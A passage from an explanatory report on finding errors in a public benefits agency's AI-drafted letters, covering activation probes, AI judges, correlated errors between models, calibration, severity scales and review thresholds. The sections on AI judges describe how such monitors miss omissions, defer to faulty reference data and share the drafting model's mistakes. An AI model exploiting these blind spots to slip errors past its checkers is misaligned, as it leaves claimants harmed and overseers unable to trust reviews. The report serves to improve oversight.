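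On confident answers alone, the probe did better than the best single output signal for all three models (AUROC 0.70–0.77 against 0.55–0.62). Its advantage was largest when the model had found the right figures but calculated wrongly, or had given the answer the wrong sign. Llama-3.1 made too few confident errors for this advantage to change its overall result much.

The results on TAT-QA were inconclusive because the portion Wang used to test review rankings had only 70–146 wrong answers per model. A probe trained on one dataset did poorly on the other, usually worse than the output signals, even though both datasets consist of questions about financial filings. The benefits agency would therefore probably need a separate probe for each kind of letter. Wang didn't test large models, free text, or models that reason at length before answering. The tested models got 30–40% of FinQA questions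 wrong, whereas 1% of the agency's letters are wrong. The agency's auditors can read only 4% of the letters, which is less than the smallest share in the table.

Probes also have trouble detecting repeated errors, though less than semantic entropy does. Tan and colleagues improved detection by having a second model read the answer and adding a probe on that model's activations. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, this raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

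### A second AI model as judge

An AI judge is a second model that reads the letter, the claimant's file and the relevant rules, and reports any errors it finds. It needs no access to the drafting model's internals, can explain its alerts, and can catch mistakes that no rule covers. The agency pays for it to read every letter and file, and pays more if it has to search for evidence. In the study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps to check the citations in each legal excerpt. It found 84.4% of the faulty citations, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about 41% of the citations it flagged were faulty.

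Other results range widely. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), an AI judge with written marking criteria was right 92–94% of the time on a small sample. In *ReFACT* (2025), GPT-4o, now an old model, picked out the true version of a scientific text only 60% of the time. Legal judgement seems to be harder for AI judges than checking facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), an AI model graded other models' answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement appeal board, and its marks differed substantially from those of human examiners.

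AI judges are especially poor at noticing what an output leaves out. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took accurate clinical notes and made copies with one error each, either an added or altered fact or a missing one. They tested eight versions of an AI judge, with extended reasoning switched off, and measured how often each scored the faulty copy below the original. The versions did so for 79–94% of added or altered facts but only 50–63% of omissions, where chance is 50%. On separate medical texts in which doctors had marked the errors, the best version found 51.3% of the faulty texts while wrongly flagging 10% of the sound ones.

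Rewording the instructions or polling the judge eight times barely helped it detect omissions. The judge did better when it listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. Another version, which needed only one prompt, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. At the benefits agency, a false-alarm rate of 2.7% would produce about 270 false alerts a day, and a rate of 6.2% would produce about 610, which is more than the auditors can read. The agency could give the judge a similar list for each letter, including the appeal deadline and every change of circumstances the claimant reported.

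Judges also tend to accept what they read. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the mistakes made by the three best small judges were cases of accepting a wrong answer. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B recognised fewer than half of the legal claims that had no support in the source. The newer Gemini 3 Flash did far better, with an F1 score of 0.97 on these claims.

Faulty reference data can mislead even a capable LLM judge. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four models to check whether answers cited internet standards that newer ones had replaced. With a correct record of replacements, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation, as a database lookup would. The researchers then deleted half of the 48 replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. A lookup would miss all 24. The judges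 could also read a summary of the old and new standards, but most relied on the record.

| Judge | Caught with no record | Caught with the faulty record | Caught with the faulty record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

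Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the catches for the three larger models, but it also brought back false alarms about standards still in force. If the agency gives its judge an outdated table of income limits, the judge may well pass the same letters that the payment check passes.

Some apparent false alarms point to real errors. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted errors in source material and counted an alert as false if the answer had avoided the planted error. When people reviewed 25 of these alerts, they found no genuine false alarms. Most pointed to a different error or to a labelling mistake. The agency should have an auditor review a sample of a judge's apparent false alarms before deciding that the judge raises too many.

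### Errors that a judge shares with the model it checks

An AI judge is useful only if it gets things right that the drafting model got wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.5% of false claims pass both models. At a correlation of 0.25, about what the study measured for models' written verdicts, 2.1% pass both, about four times as many.

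A common remedy is to choose a judge from a different developer. In tests on 15 open models, using probes to read their verdicts, this reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, shared errors rose slightly. The rate of shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an agency would do better to test particular pairs than to rely on the developers' names. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise recommends checking each pairing against known answers. It found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, because they mark a wrong answer as right when they would have made the same mistake.

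Adding more judges doesn't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their verdicts with those of 100 people per item. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is roughly:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2 votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge also went wrong in the same places, so passing cases from one to the other gained little.

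Tan and colleagues found less overlap. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the mistakes that Qwen2.5-14B consistently made. The task may explain the difference, because their models answered open questions, which can have many wrong answers. When two models wrongly judge a true-or-false claim, they necessarily give the same answer, and the same applies to judges that pass or fail letters.

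The agency can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues give each model two statements, exactly one of which must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both label both statements as true, they share an error. The test misses errors when both models consistently give the same wrong answer, as they might if both had learned last year's income limit.

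### Combining detectors

Detectors work best together when they miss different errors. Suppose the agency's detector actually consists of two checks. A set of fixed rules catches 40 of the day's 100 wrong letters, and an AI judge catches 50. If they caught the same letters, the judge would make the rules redundant and the total would be 50. If their catches are unrelated, 20 letters will trigger both, for a total of 70, which is the recall the agency has. The alerts might then divide like this:

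| What raised the alert | Wrong | Sound | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and judge | 20 | 2 | 22 | 91% |
| Rules only | 20 | 18 | 38 | 53% |
| Judge only | 30 | 178 | 208 | 14% |
| All alerts | 70 | 198 | 268 | 26% |

The last column is a simple estimate of confidence. An alert from both checks is far more likely to be a real error than one from the judge alone. But if the agency sent auditors only the alerts that both checks raised, it would miss 50 of the 70 errors, so agreement is better for ranking alerts than for filtering them.

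Counting works for two yes-or-no checks. If the agency has many detectors, or detectors that produce scores, it can train a formula to weigh them. It fits a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as Wang's probe, to past letters that auditors have marked right or wrong, using each detector's result as an input. It must then test the formula on letters that weren't used in training, or the results will look better than they are. In Wang's study, adding the output signals to the probe improved detection in five of six comparisons. The gain was largest for Llama-3.1, where AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 on FinQA and from 0.75 to 0.78 on TAT-QA.

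Before switching to a new ranking, the agency can try it on a small part of the queue. Tao and Jiang have reviewers check pairs of cases, each with one case that only the new ranking would select and one that it would drop. The new ranking takes over only if, based on the results, there is at least a 95% chance that switching the remaining cases will catch more errors. In their security tests, reaching a decision took about 5% of the review budget on average.

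### Calibrating the combined score

A combined score can rank alerts well and still be a poor estimate of how likely each one is to be wrong. The score is **calibrated** if it matches what auditors find, so that, for example, about 20 of every 100 alerts marked 20% are wrong. To check this, the agency groups past alerts by score and compares each group's average score with the share that auditors found to be wrong. Plotting these two values against each other gives a reliability diagram, on which a calibrated score follows the diagonal. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses this diagram for security alerts.

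Suppose the agency finds that only 20% of the alerts marked 50% are wrong. **Platt scaling** corrects this by fitting a curve to the auditors' decisions:

calibrated probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(A × f + B))

Here f is the original score, and A and B are the numbers that best fit the decisions. If f is expressed as the natural logarithm of the odds, a score of 50% gives f = 0. With A = −1 and B = 1.39, the formula then turns 50% into 20% and 80% into 50%.

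Platt scaling assumes that the correction follows a smooth S-shaped curve. **Isotonic regression** fits a series of steps that can only go up, so it can correct more irregular errors. It needs more data than Platt scaling, at least 200 cases according to *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026). The agency's auditors decide 268 alerts a day, enough to meet that minimum, but the agency should collect several weeks' worth to include less common types of letter. The agency can also calibrate each detector separately and average the results, as *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) does with five versions of a medical model.

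The agency then tests the corrected scores on later alerts. **Expected calibration error** is the average gap between the score and the share of alerts found wrong, with alerts grouped by score and each group weighted by its number of alerts. For example, if 30 of 150 alerts with a score of 20% are wrong, and 40 of 118 alerts with a score of 50% are wrong, the gaps are 0 and 16 percentage points, and the expected calibration error is about 7 points.

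Estimates can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for particular groups. Suppose 100 alerts are each given a 20% chance of being wrong, and half concern housing and half disability. If 5 of the housing alerts and 15 of the disability alerts are wrong, the overall error rate is 20%, but the rates for the two groups are 10% and 30%. The agency should therefore check calibration separately for each major type of letter.

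Platt scaling converts a detector's scores into estimated probabilities of error, which the agency can use to decide which alerts need a person. It normally leaves the ranking unchanged, so it doesn't help the detector find more errors. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), a calibrated score that combined several signals let a system handle 42% of cases automatically with 95% accuracy. The language model's own probability allowed almost none, because it gave too many cases similar values.

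Calibration also goes out of date. If an update to the drafting system made errors rarer, a smaller share of alerts would be real errors, but the scores would still reflect the old error rate. The agency needs to check calibration after every update, and whenever the share of alerts that auditors uphold changes.

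## Assigning severity scores and alert levels

The agency uses calibrated confidence to estimate how likely a letter is to be wrong. An auditor choosing between two alerts also needs to know how much harm each error would do. A 14% chance that a letter wrongly refuses someone disability benefit is more urgent than a 95% chance of a misspelt street name.

### Expected harm

The agency can compare the two alerts by their **expected harm**:

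expected harm = probability that the output is wrong × harm if it is wrong

Suppose correcting the misspelt street name would cost £5, and the wrongful refusal would cost the claimant £5,000 before an appeal succeeded. The expected harm is 0.95 × £5 = £4.75 for the street name and 0.14 × £5,000 = £700 for the refusal.

The agency should score confidence and severity separately because confidence depends on the detectors and can change with every software update, while severity depends on the claimant's circumstances and the law. Auditors' decisions also show whether each letter was wrong, so the agency can use them to correct the confidence scores, but it couldn't use them to correct a single combined score.

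Mandiant's *Alert Scoring at Machine Scale with a Human Touch* (2023) explains how Google's threat-monitoring service, mentioned earlier, calculates its confidence and severity ratings. Analysts write many small tests that each vote on whether an alert is malicious, and a model learns how much weight to give each vote. The weighted votes produce a confidence score from 0 to 100, and alerts scoring below 40 count as benign. A decision tree built from the analysts' rules then grades the severity of the remaining alerts. On average, 35.4% of alerts had low confidence and 3.1% had high severity.

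Filtering by confidence first would be risky for the benefits agency. Its AI judge alone raises 208 of the 268 daily alerts, and only 14% of those are real errors. A cut-off at 40% confidence would discard all 208, including 30 faulty letters, no matter how much harm those letters would do. The agency should estimate expected harm before discarding any alerts.

### What makes an error severe

Severity depends most obviously on what the person stands to lose. A wrong benefit decision can take away someone's rent money, a wrong care assessment can take away the help they need to get out of bed, and a wrong immigration decision can put them in detention. Even when the loss is only money, the amount can be a poor measure of harm, because losing £50 hurts a claimant with no savings more than one with a salary.

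Severity also depends on whether the harm can be reversed. The agency can pay arrears, but it can't restore a lost tenancy. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (2022), grades harm to the public as minimal, material or irreversible in its guide to ranking software flaws, but its thresholds suit national infrastructure. Financial harm becomes material when it would probably bankrupt several people, and irreversible when it could bring down a system such as elections. On the financial test alone, a letter that ruined one claimant would count as minimal, so a benefits agency needs its own thresholds.

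An error can also affect many people. The highest severity level used by Britain's National Health Service covers a death, permanent injuries, and effects on a large number of patients (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015, *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*). This puts severe harm to one person in the same category as minor harm to many. The benefits agency would do better to score the harm to one claimant and, separately, count the claimants affected.

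Finally, some errors are harder than others to notice or appeal. A claimant whose weekly payment appears to have fallen from £200 to £20 will probably phone the agency. In the earlier example, the claimant whose letter applies last year's income limit gets £24 a week too much and has little reason to question it. After a year, that claimant owes the agency £1,248. A letter that leaves out the appeal deadline can do even more damage, because the claimant may lose the chance to correct any other errors.

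### Severity classes, weighted scores and decision trees

**Severity classes** are the simplest way to turn these factors into a rating. Boston and colleagues adapted four classes from MIL-STD-882E and attached a response to each:

| Class | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | The failure compromises the whole process | Stop automated processing and escalate at once |
| L2, critical | The results are materially wrong or miss something significant | A person reviews the output before anyone relies on it |
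| L3, marginal | The results are worse but still usable | Staff check samples periodically |
| L4, negligible | The failure has little practical effect | Software handles it, or it waits |

The letter with the missing zero and a letter that causes someone to lose their home both belong in L2, because both are materially wrong. Classes are quick to assign but broad, and these describe damage to a process more than damage to a person. MIL-STD-882E itself pairs each severity category with a probability level in a code such as 3D, and a table converts the code into high, serious, medium or low risk.

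A **weighted score** accounts for more factors. *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* describes the US cyber incident scoring system, which uses eight: functional impact, observed activity, the location of that activity, the type of attacker, information impact, recoverability, effects on other sectors, and potential impact. Staff choose an answer for each factor, and each answer has a score. The system multiplies each score by the factor's weight and adds the results. The total, from 0 to 100, determines the incident's priority. According to CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, an agency that reports an incident receives the incident's rating within an hour.

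The order of the results can depend on the weights. Suppose the benefits agency scores four factors from 0 to 100, where higher is worse:

| Error | Loss | Irreversibility | People affected | Difficulty of noticing | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's care wrongly stopped | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 70 |
| Old phone number in 5,000 letters | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 44 |

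With equal weights, the phone number case ranks first, because the zeros lower the score of the case in which a person lost their care. Someone has to choose the weights, and no choice is neutral. NCCIC's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, an official example of the US system, advises organisations to adapt its options and values, and describes its settings as notional.

A **decision tree** avoids averaging. CISA's Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) has an analyst answer four questions about a software flaw:

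- Are attackers exploiting it, is there only a public method for doing so, or neither?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Would they gain partial or total control?
- Would the effect on essential services and public well-being be low, medium or high?

The 36 combinations of answers lead to four actions. "Track" means fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle, and "Track*" adds closer monitoring. "Attend" involves supervisors and a faster fix, while "Act" involves senior leaders and a fix as soon as possible. Only four combinations lead to "Act", and all four require evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) contrasts recommended actions like these with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a flaw a number from 0 to 10 and leaves readers to decide how to respond.

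In SSVC, irreversible harm to the public makes the answer to the last question "high" even if no essential service depends on the software. Low answers to other questions can't lower that rating, but they can still affect the final action. Some of the questions can be answered automatically. For example, *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge (2026)* treats a flaw as actively exploited if it appears on CISA's list of known cases or attackers have used it against decoy computers.

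However, the tree can't rank two alerts that lead to the same action. CISA also leaves out "unknown" as an answer and has analysts choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events. This requires reliable records, which an agency with a new AI system won't have yet. Such an agency can still use a short tree to grade harm, then multiply the result by confidence to rank the alerts.

### Why multiplying ranks goes wrong

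Many organisations rate severity and likelihood on scales such as 1 to 5 and combine them in a **risk matrix**, a grid in which each cell has a risk level. Some multiply the two ranks. This can give very different risks the same score:

| Error | Severity rank | Likelihood rank | Product | Harm | Probability | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and costly | 4 | 1 | 4 | $10,000 | 1% | $100 |
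| Common and cheap | 2 | 2 | 4 | $100 | 10% | $10 |

The products are equal, but the rare error has ten times the expected harm. Ranks only put things in order, so severity 4 needn't be twice as bad as severity 2. Here it is a hundred times as bad, because each step on the scale multiplies the harm by ten. If every step on both scales is tenfold, the agency should add the ranks instead of multiplying them, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The sums are 5 and 4, and that one-point gap correctly reflects the tenfold difference in expected harm.

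*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and two people using it can give opposite ratings to the same risk. When severe events are rare and mild ones are common, the ratings can be worse than random.

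For example, a matrix might have two rows and two columns, with frequency and severity both running from 0 to 1 and anything above 0.5 counted as high. A risk is "low" if both values are low and "medium" if only one is high. If frequency and severity always add up to 0.75, a risk with a frequency of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 rates as medium, and its expected harm (frequency times severity) is 0.09. A risk with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 rates as low, but its expected harm is 0.14. Under this condition, every "medium" risk has less expected harm than every "low" one, so choosing at random would be better than following the matrix.

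Vatanpour and colleagues tested the criticism on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Severe infections were much rarer than mild ones, with a correlation of −0.81 between frequency and severity, so the conditions for Cox's problem existed. The matrix still ranked the real infections correctly, and the researchers produced a reversal only by generating extra cases from a curve fitted to the data. They confirmed that the levels were crude, since the "low" level included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. They concluded that organisations should keep using risk matrices to inform decisions, but not to make them.

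Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, goes further than either, listing 24 problems and recommending fully quantitative methods instead. For alert triage, the agency can already get probabilities from calibrated detectors. Harm is harder to quantify because there is no agreed price for a lost tenancy, so the agency still needs a scale for it.

The numbers on that scale should reflect the size of the steps between levels. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 1,273 people in Britain answered questions about invented flood risks. Some saw levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The second group averaged 10.39 out of 18 on questions that compared risks, against 7.61 for the first. The second group did slightly worse at reading values off the scale, perhaps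 because the labels were unfamiliar. Labels in proportion to the harm also make it valid to multiply the scores.

### How consistently people and models grade severity

Grading hundreds of alerts a day by hand would use up the auditors' time, so the agency might ask an AI model to do it. At the University of Gloucestershire, Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, had eight models sort 178 security alerts into low, medium, high and critical. Four of the results show the range:

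| Model | Alerts given the right level | High or critical alerts recognised as such | Lower alerts wrongly raised to high or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 50% | 37% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22% | 83% | 47% |
| Olmo 3 | 19% | 100% | 83% |

About three quarters of the alerts were low priority, so always answering "low" would have matched more labels than any of the models did. The best F1 score, averaged over the four levels, was 32%. Three models labelled none of the medium alerts correctly, and no model labelled more than a quarter of them correctly. Olmo 3 caught every serious alert, but only because it rated almost all alerts as serious.

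These results probably understate what models can do. The instructions named the four levels without defining them, and most of the models are now old. The "right" levels also came from the settings of the tools that raised the alerts. The researchers chose these as a reproducible standard, but a model could disagree with a tool's setting and still be right about the harm. The set had only five critical alerts, so the results for that level are especially uncertain.

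*Narratives Mislead* (2026) compared models' CVSS ratings of real software flaw reports with 240 ratings that software vendors had validated. It found that the models erred in consistent directions because they misapplied particular boundaries in the CVSS rules. The agency could correct such errors more easily than random ones, by clarifying the relevant definitions. The researchers also restructured four reports to leave out the description of the attack, with mixed results.

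Models may also weigh kinds of error differently from people. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people rated colour errors and age errors about 20 points apart, while GPT-4o rated them only 2 points apart. Removing the accompanying picture shifted GPT-4o's ratings by 32 points and people's by about 2. The agency should therefore test a model on the same material it will rate in use.

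Such a test has to cover every level. *MHSafeEval* (2026) had a model grade harm in 100 counselling dialogues from 1 to 5, but the two experts who checked it only marked each dialogue as harmful or not. The model found 95.2% of the dialogues that both experts called harmful, but its kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was only 0.34. Neither figure measures whether the model can tell a 3 from a 5, the distinction that would decide an alert's place in the queue.

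People disagree about severity too. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of how language models can harm disabled people, four annotators rated test prompts. Their agreement was 0.86 on which disability a prompt concerned but only 0.43–0.56 on severity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. One annotator's median harm rating was 2 and another's was 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically. Each gave the highest ratings to harms close to their own experience of disability, so the agency should involve claimants as well as staff when it sets the scale.

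Because the annotators agreed more on order than on numbers, it should help to give auditors a few example letters for each level and ask which one a new letter most resembles. Detailed definitions may help models as well. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three models and three people labelled conversations by the user's intent. For non-violent crime, the models disagreed on 84 of every 1,000 conversations and the people on 301. For harassment, the gap was small, with 38 for the models and 43 for the people. Intent may be easier to label than severity, and models that make the same mistake will also agree with each other.

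The agency should check whether each auditor is consistent over time. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) tested this by having security staff rate the same flaws again nine months later. The idea came from an expert who had scored one flaw twice, with no new information, and got different results.

### A four-level scale for the benefits agency

The Australian standard leaves each agency to define its own severity levels. The benefits agency might use these, with points that rise tenfold at each step:

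| Severity | Points | What the claimant could lose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | Nothing of importance | A misspelt street name |
| Moderate | 10 | A small sum, or a short delay that the agency can put right | A debt repayment set £3 a week too high |
| Serious | 100 | Money for essentials, or the chance to appeal | A weekly payment with a missing zero |
| Critical | 1,000 | Their home, liberty, care or whole income, or anything the agency can't restore | A wrongful refusal of disability benefit |

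An auditor or a model starts at the bottom row and works up, stopping at the first description that fits. A Moderate error becomes Serious if the claimant is unlikely to notice it. The letter with last year's income limit is therefore Serious, because an unnoticed overpayment of £24 a week can grow into a large debt.

The points mean that ten Serious errors are as bad as one Critical error. That is a moral judgement, and the agency should publish it so that people can object. Multiplying the points by confidence gives the expected harm, which sets the alert level and therefore the response time:

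| Alert level | Expected harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 50 | Missing zero, with 90% confidence: 0.90 × 100 = 90 |
| 2 | More than 10, up to 50 | Old income limit, flagged by the AI judge alone: 0.14 × 100 = 14 |
| 3 | More than 1, up to 10 | Repayment £3 too high, flagged by a fixed rule alone: 0.53 × 10 = 5.3 |
| 4 | 1 or less | Misspelt street name, with 95% confidence: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 |

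The possible refusal of disability benefit described at the start of this section scores 0.14 × 1,000 = 140, so it goes to Level 1 even though it is probably a false alarm. If confidence were only 0.5%, it would score 5 and drop to Level 3. Detectors have trouble estimating such small probabilities, and the harm is too great to rely on their estimates, so the agency keeps every Critical alert at Level 2 or above.

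### The 220-run experiment

The scale so far treats each letter separately, and an experiment by Boston and colleagues shows how that can go wrong. They tested an early-stage AI system that checks company accounts, using sets of ten financial documents from 120 invented companies. For 100 of the companies, they made one clean set and one with a planted error, such as a wrong total, quantity or date. The other 20 had only a clean set, which made 220 runs in all.

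Eight monitors checked the system's activity, using only fixed rules and statistics. The researchers gave each monitor a severity class in advance. Software would track L3 findings automatically, and a person would investigate L2 findings. The monitors produced 10,453 findings:

| Source | Findings | Class | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on extracted data | 10,057 | L3 | The system read every type of document as if it were an invoice |
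| Check for missing documents | 220 | L2 | The simulator counted hidden files, so it expected 20 documents instead of 10 |
| Comparison of data extraction between runs | 23 | L2 | Some runs extracted less data than others |
| Other monitors | 153 | L3 | Unusual timings or results |

The 243 L2 findings went to people, a 43-fold reduction. The researchers put the reduction at 445-fold if they exclude the 220 findings that the simulator caused. Neither figure measures whether the queue contained the right findings.

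The monitors fired in the same pattern with or without a planted error, and the AI system itself reported no problems in any document. The researchers attribute this null result to the invoice defect. They expect monitors to detect individual errors only after engineers repair such defects, but they haven't yet tested this.

The fixed classes contributed to both problems. The missing-document check raised the same false alarm 220 times, and each one went to a person as L2. If the triage had also used confidence, the rest could have moved down the queue after a few were marked as false alarms. Routing used severity alone because a simulation couldn't supply realistic figures for probability or exposure. The invoice defect was serious enough to hide every planted error, yet none of its 10,057 findings went to a person, because each was only marginal on its own. The researchers knew about the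 defect before the experiment, but an agency that didn't know could have noticed it by comparing runs, since every run produced about 46 of these findings.

### One defect in thousands of letters

Suppose an overnight update to the benefits agency's AI system sets debt repayments £3 a week too high in 2,000 letters, and a fixed rule flags them all. Each alert has an expected harm of 5.3 and goes to Level 3. Together, the recipients would overpay by £6,000 a week. At 400 letters a day, the auditors would need five days to read them all, and they would start only after finishing the more urgent alerts.

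The agency can instead group alerts that seem to have the same cause and score the group:

expected harm of a group = confidence × harm per letter × number of letters

This gives 0.53 × 10 × 2,000 = 10,600, far above the threshold for Level 1. A risk matrix has no equivalent step. According to the international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote, users of a matrix can't say that a particular number of low risks equals a medium one. CISA does tell analysts in its guide to consider whether a flaw in several systems counts as one or many, and notes that quantity can matter.

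Grouping also makes the review faster. If the 2,000 alerts had separate causes, a confidence of 53% would mean that about 1,060 of the letters were wrong, and the auditors would have to read all 2,000 to find them. With a single cause, there is roughly a 53% chance that all the letters are wrong and a 47% chance that none are, so the auditors could probably find out which by reading five or ten.

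Software can group alerts in the agency's log that share the same model version, rule and faulty field. Once an auditor confirms the defect, staff can search the log for letters with the same defect that no detector flagged and for those already sent. The formula's letter count should include both, since those claimants face the same loss.

A group that is too broad can hide errors. If the agency grouped alerts by rule alone, the 2,000 letters might include 20 in which the repayment was wrong for another reason, such as a debt that belonged to someone else. An auditor who read ten letters would probably miss them. The sample should include different benefits and dates, and when the auditor closes the group, only the alerts that match the confirmed cause should close.

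Small harms don't always add up to a large one. Under the formula, an alert for 2,000 misspelt street names would score 1,900 and go to Level 1, ahead of an alert for a claimant whose care may have been stopped by mistake. The agency can prevent this by capping groups of Minor errors at Level 3.

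## Setting thresholds and routing alerts to auditors

The alert levels rank the agency's alerts but don't determine how far down the ranking its auditors should read. That depends on what a review costs, how much harm it is likely to prevent, and how many other alerts are waiting.

### The break-even rule

A review is worth its cost when:

probability of error × harm × chance that the auditor catches the error > cost of the review

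Dividing both sides by the harm and the catch rate gives the lowest probability at which a review pays:

threshold = cost of the review ÷ (harm × catch rate)

Suppose a review costs $10 and auditors catch 80% of the errors that reach them. If an error would do $2,000 of harm, the threshold for review is an error probability of 10 ÷ (2,000 × 0.8), or about 0.6%. If it would do $50 of harm, the threshold is 25%. An agency that used 25% for every letter would not review one with a 14% chance of being a wrongful refusal. Lowering the threshold to 0.6% for every letter would make auditors spend time checking for minor errors such as misspelt street names.

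The formula counts only the harm that a review can still prevent. If catching the $2,000 error after the letter has gone out would save $500, the threshold would rise to 2.5%. The rule also assumes that auditors never make a correct letter worse. If they wrongly changed one correct letter in 100 and each change did $500 of harm, the threshold for the $2,000 error would rise from 0.6% to about 0.9%.

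Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive almost the same threshold from a mathematical model of staff who check AI drafts. Their threshold is the cost of a reviewer's time divided by the product of the review's effectiveness and the loss from a missed error. In their model, the best review length grows with the logarithm of the risk, because each extra minute of checking finds less than the one before. An alert at eight times the threshold should therefore get three times as much review time as one at twice the threshold.

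A price of $10 per review makes sense only if the agency can buy as many reviews as it wants. With the detector described so far, 30 of the 9,732 unflagged letters are wrong, or about 0.3%. If errors did $5,000 of harm on average, the break-even threshold would be 0.25%, and the agency should read all of those letters too, which would take more than 240 extra auditors. With a fixed team, the agency should weigh each review against the harm that the auditor could have prevented by reading another alert, rather than against the $10 price.

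The agency should therefore rank alerts by the harm a review would prevent per minute, and auditors should work down the list until they run out of time. Suppose one Level 1 alert has an expected harm of 80 points and takes 40 minutes to check, while another has 60 points and takes 12. If auditors are equally likely to catch either error, they should start with the second, which has 5 points of expected harm per minute of review, compared with 2 for the first. Auditors using this ranking alone would always pass over complicated cases, so those cases also need a deadline.

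### Two thresholds for the benefits agency

The agency is considering loosening its detector's threshold to catch some of the 30 errors a day that get through. It also wants to read 50 randomly chosen letters a day, since only a random audit can show what the detector misses.

| | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | 268 | 377 |
| Errors flagged | 70 | 80 |
| Precision | 26% | 21% |
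| Reviews a day, with 50 random audits | 318 | 427 |
| Share of the 400-review capacity | 80% | 107% |

The looser threshold adds 109 alerts, which contain only 10 errors. Auditors therefore review about 11 added alerts for each extra error they find, compared with fewer than four alerts per error under the stricter threshold. Overall precision falls only from 26% to 21% because it also counts the alerts that the stricter threshold would have raised.

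At $10 a review, those 109 alerts cost $1,090. Auditors who catch 80% of errors would stop eight of the ten errors, at about $136 each. Many benefit errors do more harm than that, so the looser threshold passes the break-even test. The agency still can't adopt it with ten auditors, because 27 of each day's 427 reviews would go undone, leaving a backlog of 540 letters after 20 working days.

Cutting the random audits to 23 a day would bring the workload down to capacity, but it would weaken the agency's only check on unflagged letters. An eleventh auditor would raise capacity to 440 reviews a day, but the team would still be 97% busy. It would be cheaper to follow the break-even rule and loosen the threshold only where an error would be Serious or Critical. If 44 of the 109 extra alerts fell into those classes, the total would be 362 reviews a day, or about 90% of current capacity.

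The stricter threshold can also create work. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that errors which escape review often return as complaints and corrections for the same staff to handle. Each auditor reads 40 letters in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes, so skipping the 109 alerts saves about 22 hours but lets through eight errors that the auditors would have caught. If each error later took the team more than about 2.7 hours to correct, the stricter threshold would increase its workload.

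### Why queues lengthen near full capacity

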